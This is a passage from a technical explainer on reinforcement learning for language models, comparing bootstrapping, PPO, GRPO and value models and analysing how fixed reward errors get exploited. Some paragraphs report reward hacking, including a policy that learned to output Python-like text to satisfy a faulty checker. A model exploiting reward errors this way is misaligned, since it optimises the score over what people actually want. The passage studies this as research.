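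The response lengths suggest that something went wrong with PPO on Llama. When asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO policy produced one sentence, which said that stretching too hard can cause muscle soreness or injury. The RLOO policy's response also included the cause and advice to stretch gradually. Value errors can shorten responses, as they did at ByteDance, where the value model started as a copy of a reward model. Ahmadian and colleagues don't say how they initialised their value model. Bootstrap bias can't be the only influence on length, because the other three methods in the table don't have it and their responses still ranged from 39 to 61 tokens.

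Length also makes the win rates harder to interpret. The paper reports win rates and lengths for eight methods on this task, and among the six with the shortest responses, win rate rises with average length. GPT-4 was asked which response was more helpful, so the longer responses may have been better, or GPT-4 may have favoured length. The paper did not check GPT-4's choices against human judgements.

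REINFORCE and the policy gradient with λ = 1 finished within 3 points of each other in every comparison. Ahmadian and colleagues take this as confirmation that modelling partial responses is unnecessary. But the two methods have the same expected gradient, so comparing them tests whether a learned baseline reduces noise more than a moving average does, not whether bootstrapping helps. On these short responses, the learned baseline apparently didn't reduce noise more.

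The difference in quality was smaller in an independent implementation. Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) reported that RLOO was competitive with PPO in win rates judged by GPT-4, while using about 50 to 70% less memory and running two to three times as fast. Saving memory and time was a strong reason to drop the value model even if quality stayed the same. Li and colleagues give it as one of two reasons researchers moved away from value models. The other was that the estimates seemed too unreliable to justify the effort.

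All of this evidence comes from models released in 2023 with up to 7 billion parameters, a limit of 512 tokens during fine-tuning, and replies that were usually far shorter. It supports avoiding a low λ in that setting, but it doesn't show whether to do so for responses of several thousand tokens, where the return is much noisier and the policy depends much more on value estimates.

### Bootstrapping as policy evaluation

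Brown and colleagues question the argument's underlying assumption that bootstrapping exists only to reduce variance. In other branches of reinforcement learning, it is a way to find out how good a policy is. This procedure, called policy evaluation, starts with any estimates and repeatedly replaces each with the average reward of the next step plus the estimate for the state that follows. If the policy stays the same, the estimates approach the true values. On this view, later rounds of the calculation will correct an early wrong estimate.

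They link this idea to PPO through an algorithm called KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ). It learns an action value $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after choosing token $a$ in state $s$, and writes it in terms of the policy and a state value:

$$Q(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)} + V(s)$$

The formula gives a token a higher value than the state if the policy has made that token more likely than it was originally. Learning better action values therefore changes the policy automatically. KLQ trains $Q$ to match returns that mix observed rewards with later estimates, using λ as GAE does.

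Brown and colleagues prove that these updates match those of a modified PPO that replaces clipping with a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. The proof assumes that each round fits the targets exactly, which a neural network trained for a few steps won't do. Within those limits, PPO's bootstrapped advantages can be understood as part of an evaluation that continues from one batch to the next.

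In the two-token example, the value model starts with estimates of 0.5 after A and 0.7 after B, when the true values are 0.6 and 0.5. If each round of training halves the error, the estimates become 0.55 and 0.6, and then 0.575 and 0.55. After two rounds, A has the higher estimate and the policy receives the right signal. The bias was temporary, but the damage depends on how far the policy moved towards B in the meantime. If the policy had almost stopped writing A, the value model would have been trained on few responses that start with A, and its estimate for them would have improved slowly.

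The mathematical guarantee is weaker for language models than for most other applications. Brown and colleagues show that each round of exact evaluation multiplies the largest error by at most

$$\gamma\,\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\lambda\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, this factor is about 0.83, so errors shrink by at least 17% per round. With γ = 1, the setting they use for language models, the factor is 1 for every λ below 1, and the bound no longer guarantees any improvement. Exact evaluation would still succeed if responses have a maximum length, because the estimates become correct for at least one more token per round, working backwards from the end. But both guarantees require a fixed policy, and in RLHF the policy changes with every batch.

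Brown and colleagues also tried different values of λ in KLQ, training a policy based on Pythia-1B on the same two tasks with learned reward models. The usual setting of 0.95 performed at or near the best. With higher values, the policy sometimes learned faster at first. They point out that this conflicts with the 2024 finding that λ = 1 is best.

The difference in batch size may account for much of the conflict. KLQ trained on 192 responses per batch, while the 2024 appendix gives 2,048 for Llama. A larger batch reduces variance but not bias, so it favours a higher λ. If so, both results could be right for their own settings. The studies also differ in algorithm, model size and number of updates, and Brown and colleagues caution that they could not repeat many runs to reduce the effects of noise.

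## When is bootstrapping worth its bias?

A larger batch of responses reduces an estimate's noise but not its bias, so bootstrapping should help most when batches are small. Wei and colleagues tested this prediction in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They compared PPO, which bootstrapped from a value model, with GRPO, which has none, at batch sizes from 4 to 65,536.

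### How close a batch comes to the right direction

They judge a gradient estimate by its direction, using the cosine of the angle between it and the true policy gradient $g$. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. An estimator's alignment, $c$, is the cosine between $g$ and the average estimate $\mu$, which an unlimited batch would give. Its noise scale, $\nu$, is the variance of the estimate from a single response divided by $\|\mu\|^2$.

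In a batch of $B$ responses, the part of the gradient that lies along $g$ averages $c\|\mu\|$. Noise adds nothing to this average, but it makes the gradient longer in other directions, so the squared length averages $\|\mu\|^2(1+\nu/B)$. Dividing the first quantity by the square root of the second gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\hat g_B, g)\big] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

The formula is approximate because it treats the gradient's length as the same in every batch. While $B$ is far below $\nu$, quadrupling the batch roughly doubles the cosine. Once $B$ is far above $\nu$, the cosine levels off at $c$.

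Suppose a bootstrapped estimator has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, and an unbiased one has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 400$. These values are invented, but they show the pattern:

| Responses per batch | Bootstrapped | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 433 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 4,096 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

Setting the two cosines equal and solving for $B$ gives the batch size at which the lead changes hands:

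$$B^* = \frac{c_{\text{boot}}^2\,\nu_{\text{unb}} - c_{\text{unb}}^2\,\nu_{\text{boot}}}{c_{\text{unb}}^2 - c_{\text{boot}}^2} = \frac{0.64\times400 - 1\times100}{1-0.64} \approx 433$$

Lighter bootstrapping typically raises both $c$ and $\nu$. With $c = 0.95$ and $\nu = 200$, the crossover moves to about 1,650 responses, and beyond it the unbiased estimator's lead in cosine is at most 0.05. A lead that small may not show up in a training run. If both noise scales were ten times larger, the crossover would come at a batch ten times larger.

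The formula for $B^*$ assumes that the bootstrapped estimate points in at least roughly the right direction. In the earlier example with tokens A and B, one-step bootstrapping has no noise and an alignment of −1, so its cosine is −1 at every batch size.

### Where GRPO catches up

Wei and colleagues ran the comparison on simulated control, mathematics and computer use. In the control tasks, small networks learned to swing up a pendulum or make a jointed robot called HalfCheetah run, over 5, 25 or 200 actions, and the simulator supplied the reward. In mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter language model received a verifiable reward for its final answer. In the computer tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model typed commands into a terminal for up to 64 turns and received a reward, also verifiable, based on hidden tests of the machine's final state.

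PPO used the length-dependent λ described earlier, with α at 0.1, which means heavy bootstrapping, or at 0.5 or 1.5, which mean lighter bootstrapping. The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics tests, in per cent, over three training runs:

| Responses per batch | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
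| 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |

The best version of PPO leads GRPO by 2.7 points with 4 responses per batch and by 1.9 with 16. With 1,024 or more, GRPO leads or ties every version of PPO. Heavily bootstrapped PPO gains less than a point between 256 and 4,096 responses, a plateau that a low $c$ would produce.

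In the terminal tasks, both versions of PPO (α = 0.5 and 1.5) beat GRPO at 128 and 512 responses per batch, by up to 5.9 points. At 2,048, all three methods finished within 0.6 points of one another. Each result comes from a single training run. The researchers repeated the tests eight times, but that doesn't show how much a second training run would have differed.

GRPO generally needed larger batches to overtake bootstrapped PPO on longer tasks. On the pendulum, it overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO at a batch size of 4 with 5 actions, 256 with 25 actions, and 65,536 with 200 actions. On HalfCheetah with 200 actions, lightly bootstrapped PPO still led at 65,536, the largest batch size tested.

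The control tasks were small enough for Wei and colleagues to estimate the true gradient from about two million simulated attempts at each checkpoint and compare it with the gradients from smaller batches. The cosine formula predicted the results closely, with a median error of 0.003 on HalfCheetah and 0.015 on the pendulum. GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 on HalfCheetah as the task grew from 5 actions to 200, which fits the later crossovers.

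The value model didn't always reduce the noise. PPO's estimates had lower alignment than GRPO's at every HalfCheetah checkpoint from update 500 onwards, but they had a lower noise scale in only 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, by this measure, bootstrapping added bias without reducing noise, so it didn't help at any batch size.

Nobody has made the same measurements for a language model. Wei and colleagues compared compressed gradients in one mathematics run, but only to check how many responses GRPO should sample per problem. Cosine is also less closely related to progress in language-model training, which uses slightly outdated samples and an optimiser that rescales each parameter separately. The language-model results fit the predicted pattern but don't confirm that alignment and noise scale cause it.

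Either method can require less compute. In the terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 and 128 responses per batch slightly outscored GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours compared with GRPO's 342. PPO's figure leaves out about 50 hours of value pretraining shared by all the PPO runs, but even with all of it added to this run, PPO used less than half as many GPU-hours as GRPO. With 2,048 responses per batch, GRPO matched PPO's accuracy using 18 to 29% less compute.

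### How much of the lead comes from bootstrapping?

PPO's lead at small batches may not come entirely from bootstrapping, because a value model can also reduce noise in two ways that don't add bias. It gives each token its own baseline, and it lets developers sample one response per prompt, where GRPO needs several.

Choi and colleagues derive the effect of sampling several responses per prompt. With $B$ responses in total and $m$ for each prompt, and a baseline that doesn't depend on $m$, the covariance of the batch gradient is

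$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{1}{B}\,\Sigma_{\text{within}} + \frac{m}{B}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}$$

The first term comes from differences among responses to the same prompt, and the second from differences among prompts. The second term is eight times as large with eight responses per prompt as with one. In the mathematics runs with 16 responses per batch, each GRPO update used four problems and each PPO update used 16.

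A cleaner test would compare bootstrapped PPO with PPO at λ = 1. Wei and colleagues ran this comparison only in the control tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores at λ = 1 were within 0.004 of those at α = 1.5 for every batch size, so light bootstrapping contributed almost nothing there. Any lead that version of PPO had over GRPO presumably came mostly from the better baseline and the more varied starting points.

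In mathematics, the closest available comparison is between heavy and light bootstrapping. On the problems the researchers used to choose checkpoints, heavy bootstrapping (α = 0.1) scored 45.5 with 16 responses per batch, and light bootstrapping (α = 1.5) scored 43.2. With 4,096 responses, heavy bootstrapping scored 54.1 and light bootstrapping 57.5. The theory predicts this trade-off. But on the five separate tests, heavy bootstrapping's advantage at the small batch size was only 0.4 points, about the size of its standard error, while its loss at the large batch size was 1.2 points, more than five standard errors. The harm from heavy bootstrapping at large batches is therefore better established than its benefit at small ones.

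In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage for a value model at a batch size of 128, and the same caution applies. They used verifiable rewards to train a 30-billion-parameter model on software repair and on mathematics, where it could run Python code. Their method, with α = 1.5 and one response per prompt, beat a GRPO variant with the same clipping rule by about 4 points on each of four mathematics tests and by 2.8 points on software repair.

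They didn't vary λ, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of bootstrapping. Their system also trains on each response as soon as it is finished, while GRPO must wait for the slowest response in its group, by which time the policy may have changed. This gives methods with a value model an advantage whether or not they bootstrap. The result also depended on how often they updated the value model. When they updated it once per policy update instead of twice, the score on one of the mathematics tests fell from 74.8 to 69.8.

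### Values of λ close to 1

If heavy bootstrapping costs accuracy at large batches, a developer might still gain from a little of it. The evidence is thin. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey, report that nearly all language-model methods use Monte Carlo returns and that bootstrapping remains largely unexplored. The comparisons that do exist disagree:

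| Task and reward | Settings compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles, verifiable | 0.999888 and 1 | 0.999888 earned clearly more reward |
| Simulated control, reward from the simulator | α = 1.5 and λ = 1 | Scores within 0.004 |
| 1,460 mathematics problems, verifiable | 0.99, α = 0.4 and λ = 1 | α = 0.4 gave the best balance of speed and test accuracy |
| Competition mathematics at ByteDance, verifiable | 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 1 | 0.95 and 0.99 were best, and 1 was far behind |

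The comparison on reasoning puzzles comes from Venkatraman and colleagues, who otherwise used λ = 1. They chose 0.999888 so that the first token of an 8,192-token response would keep 40% of its weight on the real reward. Ordinary searches over λ don't include values this close to 1. Even at 0.999, the same token would keep only 0.03%, and at 0.95 practically nothing. A study that finds 1 works better than 0.95 is therefore evidence only against heavy bootstrapping, because it doesn't test light bootstrapping.

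The gain appeared with both an ordinary value model and one with extra information. This is somewhat surprising because such a high λ removes little noise. A TD error 1,000 tokens ahead keeps 80% of its variance, and one 6,000 tokens ahead keeps 26%. Each setting had only two runs, so the result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

The lack of a difference in the control tasks is consistent with this. Those tasks had at most 200 actions, and the value model's input included the reward accumulated so far, so bootstrapping had less noise to remove.

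Other researchers use λ = 1. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) trained models of up to 32 billion parameters by plain PPO with λ = 1 and a verifiable reward. Starting from the same model, this approach outperformed DeepSeek's R1-Zero method on three benchmarks in a tenth of the training steps. This shows that large-scale training can work without bootstrapping, but not that a λ slightly below 1 would have done worse.

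*Best Practice Critic Optimization*, the study with 1,460 problems, suggests that the results disagree because the right λ depends on how good the value model is. The starting model could already solve every problem in the study, so a sound method should have reached nearly full marks. Training was stable with λ = 1 but became unstable at 0.99, where the value model was predicting rewards outside the possible range of 0 to 1.

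The researchers then passed its output through a function that kept it within that range, and training at 0.99 became stable without any change to λ. The bound limits how wrong any single estimate can be, and therefore how much error it can add to a bootstrapped update.

Explained variance can also mislead when it is measured against bootstrapped targets, which contain the value model's own earlier output. They found that it quickly approached 1 while the policy's training remained unstable. Measuring it against the observed reward avoids this problem.

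After these repairs, a fixed λ of 0.99 raised the training reward fastest, but accuracy on AIME 2025, which was not in the training set, peaked early and then declined. With λ = 1, accuracy didn't decline, but the policy learned more slowly. Some of the decline may be ordinary overfitting, since the policy trained repeatedly on the same small set of problems. The decline may therefore be weak evidence of how much bias a policy can tolerate when trained on a larger set.

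### Less noise without bootstrapping

Developers can also leave λ at 1 and improve the baseline. A baseline may use information hidden from the policy, as long as that information is independent of the next token given the text so far. Venkatraman and colleagues call a value model with such information a privileged value function.

Suppose a partial solution has just derived $x = 7$. An ordinary value model must work out whether 7 is right, which may be as hard as solving the problem. A value model given the reference answer only has to compare the two. Because the problem already determines its answer, providing that answer doesn't change the partial solution's true value, but it makes the value far easier to estimate. Venkatraman and colleagues saw their largest gain on Sudoku, where judging a partly filled grid without the solution means solving much of the puzzle.

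A more accurate value model doesn't always produce a better policy. Wei and colleagues trained value models for mathematics with and without a reference solution, at α = 1.5. At the last token, the model with the solution explained 97% of the variation in outcomes and the model without it explained 53%, yet the resulting policies differed by at most 0.3 points on the five-test average. Near the start of a response, the two value models were almost equally accurate. The solution improved predictions most after the policy had already made the choices that mattered, which may be why it had so little effect on the policy.

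*Best Practice Critic Optimization* found that the reference answer sped up training on a small set of problems, but test accuracy peaked sooner and then fell. On a set of about 40,000 problems, the reference answer improved both training and test accuracy.

TETHER, also from Venkatraman and colleagues, deals with a different weakness: a new value model may predict worse than a simple average of other responses' rewards. It mixes the two:

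$$b_t = (1-\rho)\,b_{\text{others}} + \rho\,V(s_t)$$

Here $b_{\text{others}}$ is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. If that average is 0.5, the value estimate is 0.8 and ρ is 0.4, the baseline is 0.62. A success then has an advantage of +0.38 and a failure has an advantage of −0.62.

Training starts with ρ at 0, so the value model has no influence at first. After each batch, a least-squares fit finds the ρ that would have best predicted the observed rewards, and the algorithm moves ρ a small step towards that value. Only later batches use the new ρ, because a ρ fitted to a batch's own rewards would bias that batch's gradient.

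Mixing the two baselines can work better than using either alone. If their errors are equally large and unrelated, their average has half the squared error of either. In experiments with verifiable rewards, TETHER got higher rewards than the ordinary value baseline on all four tasks. Compared with the group average, it did better on reasoning puzzles and formal proofs, about the same on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and worse on Sudoku. Each result comes from two or three runs of a 4-billion-parameter model. The researchers matched the number of responses but not the amount of computation, and on the reasoning puzzles the value-based runs used twice as many machines.

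The fitted ρ rose higher on Sudoku than on any other task, so the value model eventually predicted well, yet training with the value baseline alone went worst. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that the value model was poor early on and that the policy never recovered. These runs used λ = 1, so a poor value model can apparently hurt training even without bootstrap bias.

### What learned rewards might change

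The rewards in these experiments came from answer checks, program tests, simulators or, in two cases, a language model acting as judge. Hou and colleagues simulated users whose preferred writing style changed during training, and the judge gave a single score of 1 or 0 for quality and style together. Their value-based method recovered from each change faster than one that used the average of the last 128 rewards as its baseline. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* had a judge score answers against a written rubric, and its method learned faster than a group-based one, which eventually caught up. Neither study varied λ in these tests, and Hou and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not carry over to ordinary RLHF.

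For a reward model trained on human comparisons, the best evidence on λ is still two conflicting results, one from Ahmadian and colleagues and one from Brown and colleagues. Nobody has measured $c$ or $\nu$ in that setting. Chat replies are usually much shorter than mathematical solutions, which should reduce the noise and move the crossover to smaller batches. But the noise scale also depends on how widely the scores vary and how strong the true gradient is, and either could offset the effect of length.

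Some of the methods would also need to change. Limiting value estimates to the possible range of rewards works when that range is 0 to 1, but a reward model's scores have no natural limits. The comparison with GRPO could change as well. With correct-or-incorrect rewards and 16 responses per prompt, a group with mixed results has a standard deviation of at least 0.24, so dividing by it can magnify an advantage about fourfold at most, but continuous scores have no such minimum. In one of the pendulum tasks, groups near the top of the range eventually had standard deviations hundreds of times larger than those near the bottom, and GRPO with this division fell behind GRPO without it. A reward model that gives nearly identical scores to several responses could cause the same problem.

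The cosine wouldn't detect reward errors either. Wei and colleagues define $g$ as the gradient of the reward used in training, so a cosine of 1 would mean only that the average update follows the reward model's scores.

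## Why does optimisation exploit a fixed error while noise averages out?

A reward model that overrates a response will overrate it every time the policy generates it. Noise is drawn anew for each sample, so overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out across batches. The value model's errors fall between the two, because its estimate for a given partial response stays the same until further training changes it.

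### Drift against scatter

Suppose a policy chooses between responses A and B, which both deserve a reward of 0, and starts by writing each half the time. It takes one step of size 0.001 per sample. In one version, every reward carries fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the other there is no noise, but the reward for B is always 0.1 too high. While the policy stays near one half, $n$ samples change the log-odds of B by about

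$$\text{fresh noise: } \pm\,0.001\times0.5\,\sqrt n \qquad\qquad \text{fixed error: } +\,0.001\times0.25\times0.1\,n$$

After 400 samples, the noise and the fixed error have typically had equal effects on the probability of B. After 40,000, the noise has typically moved that probability by two or three percentage points either way, while the fixed error, though a tenth as large, has raised it from 50% to about 72%. Fresh noise averages zero, so it doesn't change the expected reward that training maximises. The fixed error does change it, and 0.1 of error has the same effect on the update as 0.1 of real merit.

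Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors by corrupting a verifiable reward for arithmetic problems. Random wrong verdicts, at rates of 20% and 50%, mostly just slowed training. But when the check also accepted any response containing the word "python", the policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such errors, report that this policy ended up solving 0.6% of problems, against 85.6% with a correct check. A check that accepted "Certainly" did less damage, with accuracy levelling off at 64.3%, because a response can open with that word and still give the right answer.

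Optimisation can exploit a reward error only if the error follows a pattern that the policy can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe a 7-billion-parameter model that improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. With correct rewards it reached 75.85%. Averaged over questions, a right answer still earned 0.2 more than a wrong one, and presumably a question's wording didn't indicate whether its rewards were reversed. The averages don't explain the limits of this tolerance, since another model of similar size collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

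### The best of ten estimates

Selecting the option with the highest estimate creates a bias even when the errors in the estimates average to zero. Suppose ten options each have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An option picked in advance has an average error of 0, but the option with the highest estimate is overrated by 1.54 on average, because it has the largest error. The average overestimate is 0.85 with three options and 2.04 with 30.

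Smith and Winkler named the effect in decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). A firm might choose the project with the highest estimated value and then be disappointed when it turns out to be worth less than estimated. The effect is largest when the options are nearly tied. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their figures, three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart produce an average disappointment of 0.54, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. When the values are three standard deviations apart, the average disappointment is 0.07 and the best option is chosen 98% of the time.

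Their Bayesian remedy is to pull each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. If true values vary as widely as the errors do, the right adjustment halves the distance between the two. This removes the disappointment on average, but if every estimate shrinks by the same factor, the same option still comes first. Similarly, halving every advantage in a policy gradient would shorten the step without changing its direction.

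Reinforcement learning met the problem earlier. Q-learning, a method from 1989, learns a value for each action and bootstraps from the best-looking action in the next state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that errors averaging zero don't average zero once they have passed through the maximum. Let $n$ actions be equally good, with errors spread evenly between −ε and +ε. The largest of $n$ such draws lies on average a fraction $n/(n+1)$ of the way up the interval, so the maximum is too high by

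$$-\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon\,\frac{n}{n+1} = \varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

With five actions and ε = 0.3, the average overestimate is 0.2, and the next update builds on the inflated value. For a 60-step path with five actions at each step and a reward of 1 at the goal, Thrun and Schwartz calculated that Q-learning should fail in the worst case unless ε is below about 0.0094. In one of their robot simulations, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no path could earn more than 1. They suggested using a λ above 0 so that real rewards would replace some of the inflated estimates.

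Randomness in the rewards alone can do the same damage. In van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010), a learner could place any of 170 roulette bets, nearly all of which lose about 5 cents per dollar on average, or walk away with $0. After 100,000 rounds in which it tried every action, Q-learning valued each bet at more than $22. It took the maximum over 171 noisy estimates and used that maximum to update its estimates in the next round. If it had averaged each bet's payouts, the noise would have averaged out.

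Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, trained on different samples. One set picks the option with the highest estimate, and the other supplies that option's value. With the ten equal options, the second estimate of the winner has an average error of 0, because it doesn't depend on the errors that decided the choice. When the options differ in true value, the method can underestimate the highest true value, because the first set sometimes picks an inferior option.

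The highest estimate can be too high even when the errors aren't independent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved that if ten equally good options have estimates that are right on average, with a mean squared error of 1, the highest must be at least 1/3 too high. They also found overestimation in a neural network that learned Atari games from the score. In two games where it was extreme, scores dropped when the overestimation began, and Double Q-learning was much more stable.

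Optimisation can also exploit the critic's errors without an explicit maximum. In TD3, an algorithm for simulated robots with continuous actions such as joint forces, the policy changes each action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018), which presents TD3, proves that if the critic isn't already too pessimistic, a small step of this kind leads to a policy whose estimated value is at least its true value. This can start a feedback loop in which the critic overrates a poor action, the policy chooses it more often, and the overestimate carries over into later targets.

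TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates as the target. If the action is chosen in advance and the critics' errors are independent with standard deviation 1, the lower estimate is 0.56 too low on average. Fujimoto and colleagues accept this bias because the policy avoids actions with low estimates, so underestimates tend not to spread.

### How much of this applies to PPO?

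The 1.54 does not apply to PPO, because PPO's value model estimates the average return under the current policy, so its training target contains no maximum. If the policy chooses each of ten tokens equally often and the value model's errors after them are independent, the expected error after a sampled token is still 0.

The overestimate appears only as the policy shifts. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the policy multiplies each token's probability by $e^{0.1 \times \text{error}}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The average overrating under the new policy is about 0.09. This average would approach 1.54 only if the errors stayed the same while the policy kept updating this way until it almost always wrote the top-rated token.

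PPO also doesn't directly raise the probability of a token it hasn't sampled, whereas the TD3 policy can follow the critic's gradient towards untried actions. An overrated continuation must first appear in a batch, which then also contains its real outcome. The policy can still exploit the error if it moves far before the value model learns from that outcome.

### Correction by feedback

In a one-step task, a learner that overrates an action chooses it more often, observes its real reward and lowers the estimate, so its own choices produce the data that corrects the error. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) call this process corrective feedback in *DisCor*.

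Feedback corrects an underrated action more slowly, because the policy rarely samples it. Suppose a value model puts the chance of success at 0.7 after token A and 0.4 after token B, when the true figures are 0.5 and 0.6. A policy that learns by one-step bootstrapping moves towards A. Suppose also that each visit to a token removes 1% of the remaining error in its estimate, so halving an error takes about 69 visits. Once the policy writes A in 98 of every 100 responses, A's error halves in less than one batch of 100, while B's takes about 35 batches, or longer if B keeps getting rarer. Even when A's estimate has fallen to its true value of 0.5, it is still above B's 0.4, so the underestimate of B keeps the policy on the worse token.

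The harm from a fixed error depends on what the policy can write instead. Egashira and colleagues also tested a check that rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical notation. The policy stopped using the notation and ended with accuracy close to that of a normal run, because another format worked just as well. In the example with A and B, however, the policy loses ten percentage points by avoiding the underrated token.

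A neural network shares parameters between states, so training on responses that start with A also changes the estimates after B, possibly for the better. Sharing can also spread errors, as Kumar and colleagues showed with Q-learning on a tree of seven states, with two actions at each branch and rewards only at the four leaves. Every attempt passes through the root, but only some reach a given leaf. The leaf's estimate therefore improves slowly, and meanwhile the estimates for the states above it are updated towards a wrong value. Because the network gives similar states similar values, these bad updates can also spoil estimates that were already right.

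Visiting a state more often then doesn't help, because the target itself is wrong. Kumar and colleagues found long periods of training in which the error tended to grow most at the states the policy visited most. In one task, the average error fell quickly at first and then settled well above zero, although the network could represent the correct values and had every possible transition to learn from. They got better results by giving more weight to training examples whose targets were probably accurate. On simulated robot tasks, this method's success rate ended 50% higher than a standard method's.

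They also proved that, in some tasks with $2^H$ states, the number of updates Q-learning needs when learning from its own experience grows at least in proportion to $\gamma^{-H}$. With $\gamma = 1$, the usual setting for language models, that expression is 1 for every $H$, so the theorem doesn't show that the number of updates grows with $H$. The proof also concerns Q-learning, whose targets contain a maximum.

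Still, text branches like their tree. A prompt appears at the start of every response to it, while a particular partial response of 500 tokens may appear only once in training. Bootstrapped value targets pass outcomes back to early tokens slowly. With λ = 0.95, a correction from the end of a 1,000-token response needs around 50 rounds to have a substantial effect at the beginning. Monte Carlo targets avoid this delay and give the value model a real outcome at each visit, the same advantage as in the one-step task.

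This feedback is absent in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed data set. If the policy comes to favour an overrated action, it cannot try that action, so no worse-than-estimated outcome is added to the data. The same problem occurs briefly in PPO when it takes several steps on one batch, but it lasts only until the next batch of responses.

### The reward model stays as it was

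Developers normally retrain the value model throughout reinforcement learning but keep the reward model frozen. Suppose the reward model gives a certain kind of response 0.8, but the people whose preferences it represents would give it 0.5 on reflection. The policy learns to write such responses more often, and each one gets 0.8 again. These responses also train the value model to predict 0.8, so its error in predicting the reward falls to 0, while the reward model's own error stays at 0.3.

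The drift penalty does limit how far a frozen error can pull the policy. For the objective at the start of RLHF training, the best possible policy has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the reward model overrates one response by 0.2 and β is 0.1, the odds of that response against a correctly scored one are $e^2$, or about 7.4, times what they should be. The best policy therefore gives overrated responses too much weight. Suppose the errors are normally distributed across responses, with standard deviation $s$, and are independent of true quality. Their average is 0 under the starting model and $s^2/\beta$ under the best policy. With $s = 0.2$ and β = 0.1, the best policy's responses are overrated by 0.4 on average, or two standard deviations. Noise of the same size, drawn afresh each time a response is scored, would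 leave the best policy unchanged.

A frozen network's average error can therefore grow simply because the policy writes different text. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a frozen model that scored individual reasoning steps became less accurate as reinforcement learning went on. Developers can restore the feedback by having people compare the policy's latest responses and retraining the reward model on those comparisons. The value model doesn't need new human comparisons, because every finished response gives it a new target.

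## What changes when the reward is itself a learned estimate?

In ordinary RLHF, the policy learns from both the value model's errors in predicting the reward model's scores and the reward model's errors about what people want.

### Splitting the error

Let $h(x,y)$ be the score that people would give a complete response on reflection, and let $H^\pi(s)$ be its average over the ways the current policy might finish the partial response $s$. Leaving the drift penalty aside, $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected score from the reward model, and the value model's estimate misses the human standard by

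$$V(s) - H^\pi(s) = \underbrace{V(s) - V^\pi(s)}_{\text{value error}} + \underbrace{V^\pi(s) - H^\pi(s)}_{\text{expected reward error}}$$

The gradient splits in the same way. If $J_h$ is the expected human score, the k-step gradient estimate $\hat g$ differs from the gradient people would want by

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] - \nabla_\theta J_h = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t e(s_{t+k})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big] + \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y) - h(x,y)\big]$$

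Setting λ to 1 removes the sum that contains the value errors $e$ but leaves the last term, the exact gradient of the average reward error, unchanged. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt drops out of this gradient, as a baseline does, so reward errors bias the gradient only when they differ between responses to the same prompt.

With the human scores supposed earlier, the two-token example shows the split in numbers. The last column gives the gradient that each set of scores would produce at the start:

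| Source of the scores | After A | After B | Gradient towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on reflection | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.025 |
| Reward model, on average | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.025 |
| Value model | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.05 |

Training at λ = 1 follows the middle row. As the probability of A approaches 1, the reward model's average score rises from 0.55 to 0.60, and the score people would give falls from 0.45 to 0.40. The gradient is unbiased throughout. A larger batch, a better baseline or a perfect value model would only make this outcome more certain.

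### Whether the errors add or cancel

With one-step bootstrapping (bottom row), value errors contribute −0.075 to the gradient and reward errors contribute +0.05, so the total bias is −0.025. Removing the value errors would leave a bias of +0.05, which is twice as large.

With many parameters, the two contributions are vectors, $b_V$ from the value errors and $b_R$ from the reward errors, and the squared length of their sum is

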